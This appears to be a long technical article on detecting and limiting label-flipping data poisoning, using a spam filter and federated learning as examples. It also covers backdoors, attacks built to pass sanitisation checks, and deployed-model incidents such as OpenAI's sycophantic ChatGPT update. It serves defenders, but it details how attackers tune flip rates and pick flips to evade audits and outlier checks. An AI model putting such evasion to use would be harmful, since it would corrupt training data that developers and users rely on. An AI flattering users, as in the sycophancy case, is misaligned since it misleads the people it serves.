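Training a network twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that their true accuracy varied by only 0.03 points. The rest of the variation came from the limited size of the test set.

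For two classes, Jordan showed that the variance in test accuracy between training runs on the same data is about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With a 5% error rate and 2,000 test emails, the company's filter has a standard deviation of √(0.05/4,000), or 0.35 points, so two filters trained on identical data would typically differ by about 0.5 points. If the company trains four filters on each version of the data and averages their scores, the typical difference falls to about 0.25 points.

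Adapting a language model can be far less stable. In 1,000 runs with one older model, BERT-large, Jordan found a standard deviation of 2.24 points, nearly all of it from real differences in quality. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2%, 76.4% and 68.7%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but with that much variation a five-point drop is weak evidence that the data has changed. By their formula, a developer would need about 17 runs on each version of the data for a 90% chance of detecting such a drop. The company should therefore retrain its filter several times on unchanged data to measure the normal variation before it has to judge a suspicious drop.

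### Changing email and missing baselines

When a filter is tested on each month's new email, its score depends on the email as well as the filter. A wave of unfamiliar scams can lower the score without any tampering, and an easy month can hide an attack. Testing every filter on the same fixed set of trusted emails avoids this problem. It also makes comparisons more precise, because neither filter gets an easier test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the gain in precision for a test of 164 programming problems. For a statistically significant result, two language models had to differ by 11 points if the analysis ignored that they had answered the same problems, and by 8 points if it compared them problem by problem. Averaging repeated answers as well reduced the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

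A fixed test set goes out of date, and results on unfamiliar data can vary more between runs. Jordan estimated that the true accuracy of networks trained on photographs had a standard deviation of 0.03 points on similar photographs and 0.26 on sketches. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports a more extreme case in speech recognition, where six runs differed by at most 0.04 points in word error rate on one test set and by 8.57 on another.

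The company should therefore add a fresh batch of trusted emails from time to time and test both the old and new filters on it. If both do worse than on the original set, the emails have probably become harder to classify. If only the new filter does worse, its training is more likely the cause.

This comparison needs an earlier filter, which a company training its first one doesn't have. The company could instead train five more filters, each without one contractor's labels. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% only when one contractor's labels are left out, that contractor is a likely source of the flipped labels. If someone has flipped labels throughout the stored data, leaving out a contractor won't help. The company could then train a small filter on a separate batch of trusted emails. If 2,000 trusted emails produce a better filter than 50,000 untrusted ones, the larger set has a serious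 problem.

### Slow tampering

An attacker who adds a few flips before each retraining can keep each drop in accuracy too small to detect reliably. Suppose the company retrains monthly on about 50,000 emails, and the attacker adds 50 flips each time while the earlier ones stay in the training data. By the two-for-one estimate, the filter loses 0.2 points of accuracy a month. If the company compares each filter only with the previous month's, with a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of an alarm is about 11% each month. After 25 months the filter has lost five points. If the company compares every filter with the first one instead, the loss reaches two points after ten months, and the test detects it about 98% of the time.

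Most research on gradual attacks concerns added examples. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "boiled frog" attack, in which the attacker slowly adds more bad data to avoid detection. In *BEBP* (2018), slow poisoning significantly reduced a network-intrusion detector's performance after several rounds of retraining. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that people could also gradually shift a chatbot's behaviour by rating its answers dishonestly. Zhao and colleagues still list gradual poisoning over many learning cycles as a subject for future research, so there is little basis for estimating how well slow label flipping works in practice.

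A decline may also be sudden. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes poisoning that keeps accuracy in a normal range until one final batch makes the model fail. A system that learns continuously could fail before anyone reacts, but a company that tests each update before release can reject the bad one and keep the previous filter.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from a series of datasets, using methods that limit how far each update moves the model. They proved that these methods can't guarantee convergence to the best model if an attacker keeps shifting the data in a constant share of the updates, because the tampering is statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. A defence is possible if the attacker can tamper with only a limited number of updates, but a large change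 in the model may still come from either a tampered dataset or an honest one correcting earlier damage. To tell these apart, Hu and Duan compare two consecutive updates in a way that cancels the influence of older ones. A company with a trusted reference set can more simply check the model's accuracy on that set, which an honest correction should raise and a tampered update should lower.

### Averages that bury one class

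Damage to one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the test data, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to performance on rare classes. Even when both classes are common, a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. Suppose one-sided flips make the filter more lenient, so that it catches 88% of spam instead of 95% but accepts 99% of legitimate mail instead of 95%. Overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, while the share of spam caught falls by seven points, or about ten standard errors on the test's 1,000 spam emails.

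The company should therefore measure accuracy separately for each class and for any group where mistakes are serious. If invoices make up 1% of email, a random test set of 2,000 emails contains only about 20 invoices, so a fall in accuracy on invoices from 95% to 85% adds two mistakes. In a separate test set of 200 trusted invoices, the same fall adds 20.

A sudden change in accuracy on one class doesn't prove tampering. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the random seed of one model, the share of true statements it classified as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. One-sided label flips could produce the same pattern, so the company should retrain with a different seed before it accuses anyone.

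### How operators notice and trace a drop

Recent accounts from deployed systems describe accidental faults, but an operator would have much the same difficulty noticing and tracing a drop in performance caused by an attack. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, three software faults lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers that summer. The first began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Users soon complained, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to that model. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September.

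Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of requests affected may also have contributed. A fault in 0.8% of requests can lower average accuracy by at most 0.8 points, a drop that the spam company's test would detect only about half the time. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its live systems.

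Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool, made in March and April, that affected different users at different times and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Engineers took more than a week to find one of the causes. Another was an instruction to give shorter answers, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found its effect by removing lines from the model's instructions and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A company can trace bad labels similarly by removing one source of labels at a time and retraining.

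A case from OpenAI is closer to label tampering because user ratings were part of the training signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update made ChatGPT too eager to please. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the update passed offline evaluations, none of which specifically measured this fault, and users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it had a weakness similar to that of a test set split from tampered data. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

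### The cost of finding out late

When a finished filter fails its test, the company must repair the labels and pay for another training run, and possibly for several more to find the cause. The labels may not be at fault. Meta (2023) lists training data, live inputs, model parameters and system configuration among the factors that can affect a deployed model's accuracy. Munnik (2026), in *Metadata-Centric Root-Cause Modeling of Machine-Learning Performance Degradation Using Synthetic Data Corruption*, notes that most monitoring can detect a change in the data but cannot identify which data fault caused the loss of performance.

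Good records shorten the search. If the company saved every month's filter, it can run them all on the reference set and see when accuracy fell. If it kept only dated copies of the training data, it can retrain on the middle month's copy and keep halving the range, which finds the first bad month among twelve in about four runs. Slow tampering is harder to trace because accuracy may not drop clearly in any single month.

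If the filter is already in use, its mistakes add to the harm. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) gives the example of card fraud, where customers typically have one to three months to dispute a transaction. A bank that waits for these disputes to measure its fraud detector could let through enough fraud to bankrupt a small business. Trusted test examples avoid the wait because their labels are already known.

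Before paying for the full training run, the company can also train a filter on a random 5,000 of its 50,000 emails. This sample should have roughly the same flip rate as the full set in each large region, so the filter would show much of the damage from a large attack for about a tenth of the training cost. The company would have to compare this filter with one trained on 5,000 emails from an earlier, trusted dataset, because a smaller training set lowers accuracy even without an attack.

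## Attackers who accept less damage to stay hidden

An attacker who wants to avoid an alarm can flip fewer labels, but this does less damage. For each flip rate, the company can plot how much accuracy the model could lose against the chance of an alarm.

### The curve for a random audit

Suppose the company relabels 200 random emails and raises an alarm at 11 or more disagreements. With 3% ordinary errors, it expects six disagreements when nobody has tampered with the labels. If *d* is the disagreement rate, the exact binomial probability of an alarm is

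1 − Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(200, k) dᵏ(1 − d)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, with d = 0.03 + 0.94η,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels from 200. The table also covers an audit of 2,000 labels with an alarm at 74 disagreements, which gives about the same false alarm rate. The losses come from the two-for-one estimate.

| Flip rate η | Possible loss, points | Chance of an alarm, 200 labels | Chance of an alarm, 2,000 labels |
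|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 1% | 2 | 17% | 72% |
| 2% | 4 | 39% | over 99% |
| 3% | 6 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker who flips 1% of the labels escapes the smaller audit five times in six, but lowers the performance of the company's model by about two points at most. Flipping 5% could lower it by ten points, but the same audit catches that attack nine times in ten.

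An attacker who knows the audit's size and threshold can calculate the same table. If an alarm lets the company undo all the damage, the average damage the attacker causes is the loss multiplied by the chance of no alarm. If the audit checks 200 labels, this average peaks at about 2.5 points, at a flip rate slightly above 2%. If it checks 2,000, the average never exceeds about 0.7 points, less than a third as much.

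Repeated audits also help, because the flipped labels stay in the dataset. If the company checks a fresh 200 labels each month, a flip rate of 1% sets off at least one alarm within a year 89% of the time, but a year without tampering has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to combine the year's 2,400 labels into a single test. With the alarm set at 87 disagreements, this test detects the same attack about 80% of the time and has a false alarm rate below 5%.

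An attacker who stays below the audit's threshold can still be caught if the company also tests the filter on 2,000 trusted emails. If the company knows the filter's normal accuracy, this test detects a two-point drop 98% of the time. To keep the chance that either check raises an alarm near 30%, the attacker would have to accept a drop of about half a point.

Attackers also face a worse trade-off between damage and detection when the model is hard to damage. Chang and colleagues' small networks lost an average of 7.6 points when the attacker chose which 10% of labels to flip. If damage is proportional to the flip rate, a two-point loss requires flipping about 2.6% of labels, instead of the 1% predicted by the two-for-one estimate, and the 200-label audit detects that about half the time. RoBERTa lost only 0.8 points at a flip rate of 10%, which the audit would almost never miss. Linear models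 can be worse for the defender because they can lose more than the two-for-one estimate predicts.

### Conspicuous poisoned points

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) named the trade-off in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They studied an earlier attack that injects points into a linear model's training data. The attack placed each point where it would do the most damage, which was usually far from the real data.

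The researchers tested how conspicuous the attack points were by mixing two of them with 40 ordinary examples and running four standard outlier checks. They did this on datasets of emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Three of the four checks ranked the two attack points as the most unusual examples on every dataset. One of those three measured only the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour.

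Frederickson and colleagues then changed the attacker's objective from damage alone to

damage − φ × conspicuousness,

where φ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. In most cases, the new points no longer ranked as the most unusual, and a defender would probably have kept them.

One experiment used artificial data with 50 ordinary points and one attack point. Without an outlier check, the attack point lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a check, the most damaging point that could pass it lowered accuracy only to about 94%, so staying hidden reduced the damage by about three quarters. A point placed slightly too far out did no damage because the check removed it.

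The three thresholds the researchers tried for the check gave almost the same accuracy, between 93.9% and 94.2%, so the strictest one gained little here. They warn that a strict check also rejects honest data when the data changes over time.

These were injected points. A flip changes an example's label but not its input, so checking the inputs alone can't detect it. The company needs to check each label against its example. To stay hidden, an attacker can flip emails whose wrong labels look plausible, which is the equivalent of injecting less extreme points.

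Frederickson and colleagues also suggest that attacks on more robust models are easier to detect, because the attacker needs more extreme points to do the same damage. They present this as a general pattern and do not prove it, but it agrees with the figures for RoBERTa, where the attacker has to flip more labels.

### Attacks designed to pass automatic checks

Attackers don't always have to give up so much damage to stay hidden. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed injection attacks to pass five common automatic checks. Each check deleted the most unusual 5% of each class before training, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it did serious damage whichever check the defender used.

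By adding 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email collection and from 12% to 29% on a collection of film reviews. The Enron training set had 4,137 emails, so they added about 124. Older attacks that didn't account for the defences all failed. Koh and colleagues conclude that testing a defence only on such attacks can give a false sense of security. Paudice and colleagues, for example, tested their relabelling defence only against an attacker who wasn't trying to hide.

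The attackers had a major advantage because they knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a training procedure the attackers didn't expect, a check based on training loss removed much of the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four checks.

More importantly for label flipping, the attackers could write their own inputs. Koh and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only add real emails from the test set with the wrong labels. At 3% added data, this attack raised the error by only two points, even though the defender used just one check. That is close to the three points expected from simple mislabelled copies under the earlier estimate. The crafted emails raised the error by 21 points, about ten times as much.

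Crafted inputs do more damage than flipped labels because a linear classifier adds up evidence from thousands of words. An attacker who writes the input can choose a combination of words that shifts the classifier as much as possible while still passing every check. The attacker can also coordinate the added examples so that none looks unusual next to the others. Someone who can only flip labels has to use the emails already in the dataset, and few of them are likely to both shift the classifier strongly and look ordinary.

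Text written this way doesn't have to make sense to a person. Koh and colleagues studied only automatic defences, but note that a human expert might still find the poisoned examples odd or disagree with their labels. If trusted annotators rejected all the poisoned examples, a random audit of 200 examples would detect the 3% attack about 60% of the time, and an audit of 2,000 would almost always detect it.

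### Datasets that resisted and one that did not

The same attacks barely affected a classifier that told the digit 1 from 7. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, explains part of the difference. They calculated approximate upper limits on the damage any injection attack could do to a linear classifier if training examples too far from the centre of their class were removed.

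When the check used the true class centres, which the attacker couldn't influence, no tested attack raised the error above 4% on the digits or on a set of dog and fish photographs, even with 30% poisoned data. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. On film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the same check.

The two digits form well-separated groups, so any example near the centre of the wrong group is easy to reject. The film reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. This gave an attacker many ways to influence the classifier using examples that were not far from a class centre. The data for a spam filter that counts words is probably more like the reviews than the digits.

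In practice, the true class centres are unknown. When the check estimated them from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs, because the attacker could move the centres as well as the classifier. With 5% poison or less, both datasets remained safe. The company can avoid the problem by computing class centres from trusted emails.

Adding copies of real examples with the wrong labels did much less damage than the crafted attacks, and Steinhardt and colleagues called it too weak. Their limits assume that the check removes little useful clean data and that training and testing errors are similar. Sosnin and colleagues later computed exact limits without such assumptions, but only for a very small problem.

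### Flips chosen to look ordinary

There is less evidence about hidden attacks that change only labels. Dey and Islam tested the FLIP backdoor with an attacker who had the defender's scoring software and chose flips that would score as normal. The class-average check, which had protected the model best against an uninformed attacker, found only 1.4% of this attacker's dog-to-cat flips, while a check based on neighbours found 58.5%.

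The neighbour check was harder to evade because its score is a simple count. At one level of concealment, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the class-average check but only five that passed the neighbour check. However, switching to the check the attacker hadn't prepared for made the result slightly worse in one case and made no clear difference in the other.

Avoiding detection still made the attack much less effective. Without restrictions, the dog-to-cat trigger worked about 95% of the time. With flips chosen to avoid a check, it worked less than 30% of the time, even if the defender deleted nothing. For trucks and deer, which look much less alike, success fell from 99.9% to 1.7% when the attacker could flip an image's label only if at least a tenth of its neighbours already had the new label.

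The attacker in these tests chose which labels to flip but didn't redesign the rest of the attack, so a more determined attacker might do better. The results also concern a backdoor, and an availability attacker can evade the neighbour check while giving up less damage. If the attacker flips labels within the same group of emails, the flipped emails become each other's wrongly labelled neighbours, so the attacker doesn't have to look for emails whose neighbours already carry the wrong label.

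Suppose 1,000 similar emails make up 2% of the spam company's data. Flipping 510 of their labels, about 1% of the dataset, makes the filter wrong on the whole group. The neighbour check then flags the group's remaining correct labels instead of the flipped ones. This still raises the share of flagged labels across the dataset by about one percentage point, which the company would notice if it knew the usual share.

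The attacker can remove this signal by flipping all 1,000 labels, so that every email in the group agrees with its neighbours. The filter still loses only about two points, but the flip rate doubles to 2%. The chance of an alarm rises from 17% to 39% with an audit of 200 labels, and from 72% to over 99% with 2,000. The attacker also needs write access to the whole group instead of half of it. A neighbour check can therefore be useful even when it finds no flips, because evading it makes the attack easier to detect with an audit.

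### Surviving a clean-up

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that an attack must both escape detection and survive attempts to repair the model. Too many poisoned examples draw attention, and the developer may retrain or discard the model. Using too few makes the attack harder to detect, but the developer can then remove its effect with little effort, even without knowing that an attack took place.

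Earlier research had usually tested detection and repair separately, which made attacks look more dangerous than they were. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested the two together on image classifiers with backdoors. Their repair method adjusts the model so that it represents images differently but still classifies a small set of trusted images correctly. This preserves ordinary behaviour and tends to destroy the response to the trigger.

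The method repaired the model after every attack tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. The trusted images amounted to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% for ImageNet (about 31,000). Attacks on larger models and datasets were easier to detect but harder to repair. An attacker who directly controlled the model's parameters could make an attack harder both to detect and to repair, but changing labels doesn't give an attacker that control.

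The argument applies to availability attacks, but the repair method may not work against them. A backdoored model still works on ordinary inputs, so the repair only has to remove an extra behaviour. After an availability attack, the repair has to fix the ordinary behaviour itself, and the model has to learn the correct answers from the trusted examples. Routine repair would also make little sense if it lowered accuracy by two points, because an attack that flips 1% of the labels is unlikely to lower accuracy by more than that.

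A small trusted set can repair concentrated damage more easily than scattered damage. Suppose the company has 500 trusted emails and the attacker has reversed the filter's answer on all newsletters, which make up 10% of email. About 50 of the trusted emails are newsletters, enough to show which label is right. If the attacker has instead reversed the answers for 100 unrelated groups, each with 0.1% of email, the total loss is the same, but the company has on average one trusted email for every two groups. Spreading the damage doesn't reduce the number of flips, though, so a random audit is just as likely to detect the attack.

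### What only a lower flip rate can evade

Some checks score individual labels using their neighbours, class averages or a model's predictions. An attacker with the same data can estimate these scores in advance and choose flips that look normal. The company can make this harder by keeping its features and settings secret, but it shouldn't rely on secrecy, since a contractor may know or guess which public model it uses.

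A random audit doesn't use a score that the attacker could estimate. If the company draws n of its N labels at random after saving them, each flipped label has the same chance, n/N, of being in the sample. At a flip rate of η, the expected number of flips in the sample is nη, wherever the attacker put them. An attacker who chooses flips more cleverly can do more damage at the same flip rate, but can lower the expected number in the sample only by flipping fewer labels.

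An attacker can still weaken the audit by flipping the labels of emails that the annotators find difficult. If the annotators overlook half of the flips, the chance that the 200-label audit detects a flip rate of 2% falls from 39% to 17%.

The company can measure its own curve by repeating its stress test with the simulated attacker limited to flips that pass the company's automatic checks, and recording the accuracy lost at each flip rate. If the loss at a 1% flip rate falls from two points to half a point, the checks are useful even if they never raise an alarm. If it stays at two points, the checks add little protection against an informed attacker, and the company would do better to spend the money on a larger audit.

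## When the defender cannot see the labels

A random audit forces an attacker to flip fewer labels, but the company can run one only if it holds the labels. In federated learning, participants such as phone users, hospitals or banks keep their training data to themselves. A central server sends them the current model. Each participant trains it briefly on its own examples and returns the change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts another round. Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank all use federated learning, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues noted in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021).

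If the spam company worked this way, it couldn't relabel a sample of emails, count the labels in each class or compare an email's label with those of its neighbours. It could inspect only the updates and the filter's accuracy on trusted emails.

### Flips chosen afresh in every round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi studied an attacker who hides among honest participants and chooses new flips in every round. The attacker has write access to a share *k* of the round's examples and can flip at most a share *b* of those, so the flip rate is at most

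η = k × b.

In each round, the attacker, who knows the model's parameters and everyone's data, picks the flips that push the averaged update furthest from its honest direction. This is much easier than choosing flips for a whole training run, because within one round each flip changes the average by an amount that doesn't depend on the other flips, so the attacker can rank them without retraining. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this method finds the best flips for each round in logistic regression with plain averaging, though they aren't necessarily the best over the whole run.

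They tested the attack on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with the data split evenly among participants. Flipping labels chosen by the attack generally lowered accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, in both logistic regression and a small neural network. Even low flip rates measurably lowered accuracy.

An attacker who lacked the current parameters could train a substitute model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect that this would weaken the attack, but they didn't test it. The limit on flips also applies to each round separately, so the share of examples the attacker tampers with over a whole run may be larger than η.

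### Many participants or many flips each

A flip rate of 5% can come from write access to half the data with one label in ten flipped, or from write access to 5% with every label flipped. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared such combinations on the digits 0 and 1 and found that wide access with a small share of labels flipped often did more damage than narrow access with a large share flipped. When write access was small, flipping more of the labels within it made little difference.

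They explain that a larger pool of examples contains more of the flips that do serious damage. If all participants hold similar data, an attacker with narrow access also has too few labels in each region to change the local majority.

Tests with random flips support the same conclusion. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 across 20 participants whose data differed moderately. When 10% of the participants swapped all their labels between pairs of classes, accuracy was 74.3%. When 40% of them swapped a random quarter of their labels, which flips about the same share of labels overall, accuracy was 73.6%. The difference is small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

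An attacker who controls many participants can also flip fewer labels in each, which makes each one look more ordinary. If 3% of labels are wrong without any attack, a participant who flips a random tenth of their labels has about 12% wrong, compared with 97% for one who flips them all. But to flip the same total number of labels, the attacker has to control ten times as many participants.

### Why the updates look normal

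A participant who only flips labels still computes the update from real examples as usual, which limits what the update can contain, whereas a forged update can contain any numbers. In a spam filter that uses logistic regression, each email pushes the parameters along a line fixed by its features, with a strength proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the filter gives a legitimate email a 5% probability of being spam, the gap is 0.05 with the correct label and 0.95 with the wrong one, so the flipped email pushes 19 times as hard in the opposite direction. But the gap can't exceed 1, and a correctly labeled email that the filter badly misjudges also has a gap close to 1.

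In El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's tests, the attacker's updates were on average only 1.0004 to 1.028 times as long as honest ones, so a defence that limits the size of updates would hardly affect them. The researchers had scaled all the images to the same length, as developers often do. The ratio might be higher for a very confident model, because flipped labels then produce much larger updates than most correct ones.

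Other defences, known as robust aggregators, replace the average with something less sensitive to extreme updates. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attack still lowered accuracy under both, in these tests nearly as much as an established attack that forges updates. But their trimmed mean dropped only 10% of the values at each end, while the flip rates ranged from 5% to 45%. Write access is always at least as large as the flip rate, so in most of the tests the attacker probably sent more updates than trimming could remove.

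Theory also suggests that poisoned data is less dangerous than forged updates. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how much a single honest example can change the final model, which affects its performance on new data. If f of n participants poison their data, this sensitivity rises in proportion to f/(n − f), which stays below 1 while attackers are a minority. If attackers forge updates instead, and make up at least a third of participants, the sensitivity can rise in proportion to √(f/(n − 2f)), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2. The result for poisoned data assumes that attackers fix their data before training, so it doesn't cover attackers who choose new flips in every round.

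### When plain averaging works better

Robust aggregators can do more harm than good if participants hold very different data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed this in theory and in experiments. For example, if one hospital has nearly all the cases of a disease, its honest updates look unusual. A robust aggregator may remove them, and the model then learns little about that disease. Plain averaging keeps the hospital's updates. It also keeps the poisoned updates, but their influence is limited because they come from real examples.

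Let δ be the share of participants who are poisoned. Let ξ be the greatest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average, and A the greatest distance between a poisoned gradient and that average. Peng and colleagues proved that the error remaining after training, measured by the squared gradient, is at most proportional to

δ²A² for plain averaging, and ρ²ξ² for a robust aggregator,

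where ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below one third. If participants' data differ so much that A and ξ are about equal, plain averaging has the better guarantee. With 30% of participants poisoned, δ² is 0.09 and ρ² is at least 0.56. No method that treats all participants alike can improve on the guarantee for plain averaging by more than a constant factor. The proof relies on a tie, like the one between two rules that fit the same newsletter labels equally well.

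In one experiment, ten participants, one of whom had poisoned data, trained a small network to recognise digits. LFighter, a defence designed for label flipping, groups similar updates and discards the group it flags as suspicious. The table shows accuracy on test images.

| Difference between participants' data | Share of the attacker's labels flipped | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | LFighter |
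|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 100% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Large | 40% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Large | 100% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Extreme | 0% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| Extreme | 100% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 81.6% |

When participants' data differed only slightly, flipping about 10% of all labels did almost no damage under any method, because the attacker couldn't outvote the honest participants. When the data differed extremely, the trimmed mean was 14.5 points less accurate than plain averaging even without an attack. The attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 points for plain averaging and 7.5 for the trimmed mean, so plain averaging was still more accurate under attack.

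Plain averaging does not always do better. When participants' data differed greatly and every label was flipped, LFighter beat it by more than 11 points. Peng and colleagues recommend plain averaging if the data differ enough, or if the attack disturbs the updates no more than those differences do. A company that can't see its participants' data may struggle to tell whether either condition holds.

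*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to training without a server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours in a network. A robust aggregator can fail in this setting if poisoned participants make up a large share of one honest participant's neighbours, even if they are rare overall. The guarantee for a suitably weighted average doesn't depend on the shape of the network.

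### How many participants an attacker can control

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most research assumed far too many attackers. Leading attacks required control of up to 25% of participants. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who poison data. For attackers who forge updates, they set the maximum at 0.01%, because forging requires breaking into the devices.

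With plain averaging and 0.1% of participants poisoned, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. These losses are surprisingly large for such a small share of participants, but the flip rate could be much higher than 0.1%, because Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed each attacker to hold up to 100 times as much data as the average participant. If the spam company had 999 participants with 50 emails each and one attacker with 5,000, the attacker would hold about 9% of all the data. Limiting that attacker to 50 emails would cap the flip rate at 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a limit highly effective. Among small groups of organisations, data poisoning didn't work even against plain averaging.

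Later papers disagree about how many participants an attacker could control. *XFED*, a 2026 paper, notes that fake participants could give an attacker about 20% of the total, and argues that malware could also take over many real devices. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues that idealised tests often overstate the risk. They calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 participants at random for each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are compromised. They also found that only three of 14 federated-learning platforms offered a specific defence against poisoning.

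Changing how a model classifies one class can take many flips in federated training too. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports a test in which attackers relabelled images of circles as donuts. Relabelling 2.2% of the circle images had no effect, and the attack failed unless attackers relabelled most of them.

### Detecting flips from updates

A server can still look for flipped labels indirectly. In Rahman and colleagues' method, each participant reports, for each class, how many of its labels the current model predicts correctly. A participant that has flipped labels reports low accuracy, because the model still tends to predict the original ones. An honest participant with many difficult examples also reports low accuracy, so the server compares each report with the accuracy expected for that participant's mix of classes. The server also compares the direction of each participant's update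 to the model's last layer with the directions of the other participants' updates.

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 8 of 20 participants flipping all their labels. They compared it with LFighter and with FLTrust, which checks updates against one that the server computes from 100 trusted images.

| Method | Data differences | Attackers excluded | Honest participants excluded |
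|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFLipper | Moderate | 100% | 0% |
| LFighter | Moderate | 46% | 8% |
| FLTrust | Moderate | 92% | 44% |
| AntiFLipper | Strong | 96% | 0% |
| LFighter | Strong | 21% | 28% |
| FLTrust | Strong | 58% | 53% |
| AntiFLipper, attackers fake their reports | Strong | 4% | 6% |

Each rate comes from three runs, with 24 attackers and 36 honest participants in total. A defense that excluded none of the 36 honest participants could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 8%, even if the cases are independent.

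The last row shows the most serious weakness. Attackers can report their accuracy on the original labels instead of the flipped ones. The check on updates still caught all of these attackers when the data differed moderately. When the data differed strongly, honest updates pointed in many directions, and the method found only one attacker in 24. Rahman and colleagues also note that an attacker could try to align the last-layer update with the others, and they didn't test attackers who work together.

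When the data differed moderately, the method found every attacker who flipped only a quarter or half of their labels. But those attacks did little damage, and excluding the attackers also removed their correctly labelled data. When attackers flipped half their labels, accuracy was 71.3% with the defence and 71.9% with plain averaging.

*BRFID* (2026) reports a related signal. In a test with three participants, the attacker's own accuracy fell steadily as the attacker flipped more labels, and the server could measure this without access to the data.

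Checks on individual updates conflict with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update. Developers use it because a single update can leak private training data. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (2026) describes this as a fundamental trade-off between privacy and usefulness, since its method must compare individual updates. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they listed didn't offer secure aggregation, so the operators of those platforms could inspect each update.

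### Without a random audit

In federated training, an attacker still has to flip many labels to damage the filter's overall performance, but the company can no longer audit a random sample of the labels. It can still test the filter on trusted emails, which works nearly as well against an efficient attacker.

Being unable to audit the labels matters more when many flips do little damage, as happened with RoBERTa, because an accuracy test can easily miss such a small drop. The test also can't show which participant is responsible.

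If the participants are organisations, the company could still get much of the benefit of auditing the labels by requiring audits in its contracts. An independent auditor could relabel a random sample at each site and report only the number of disagreements, so no data would leave the site. This would be impractical with a million phones, so the company would have to rely on keeping out fake accounts and limiting how much data each participant contributes.

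## Preference labels for language models

To label preferences for a language model, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. A label flip swaps the preferred answer and the rejected one. The developer who trains the model can usually inspect the labels, unlike the server in federated learning. Flips are still hard to find because honest raters often disagree, and there is seldom a correct choice as there is when labeling spam.

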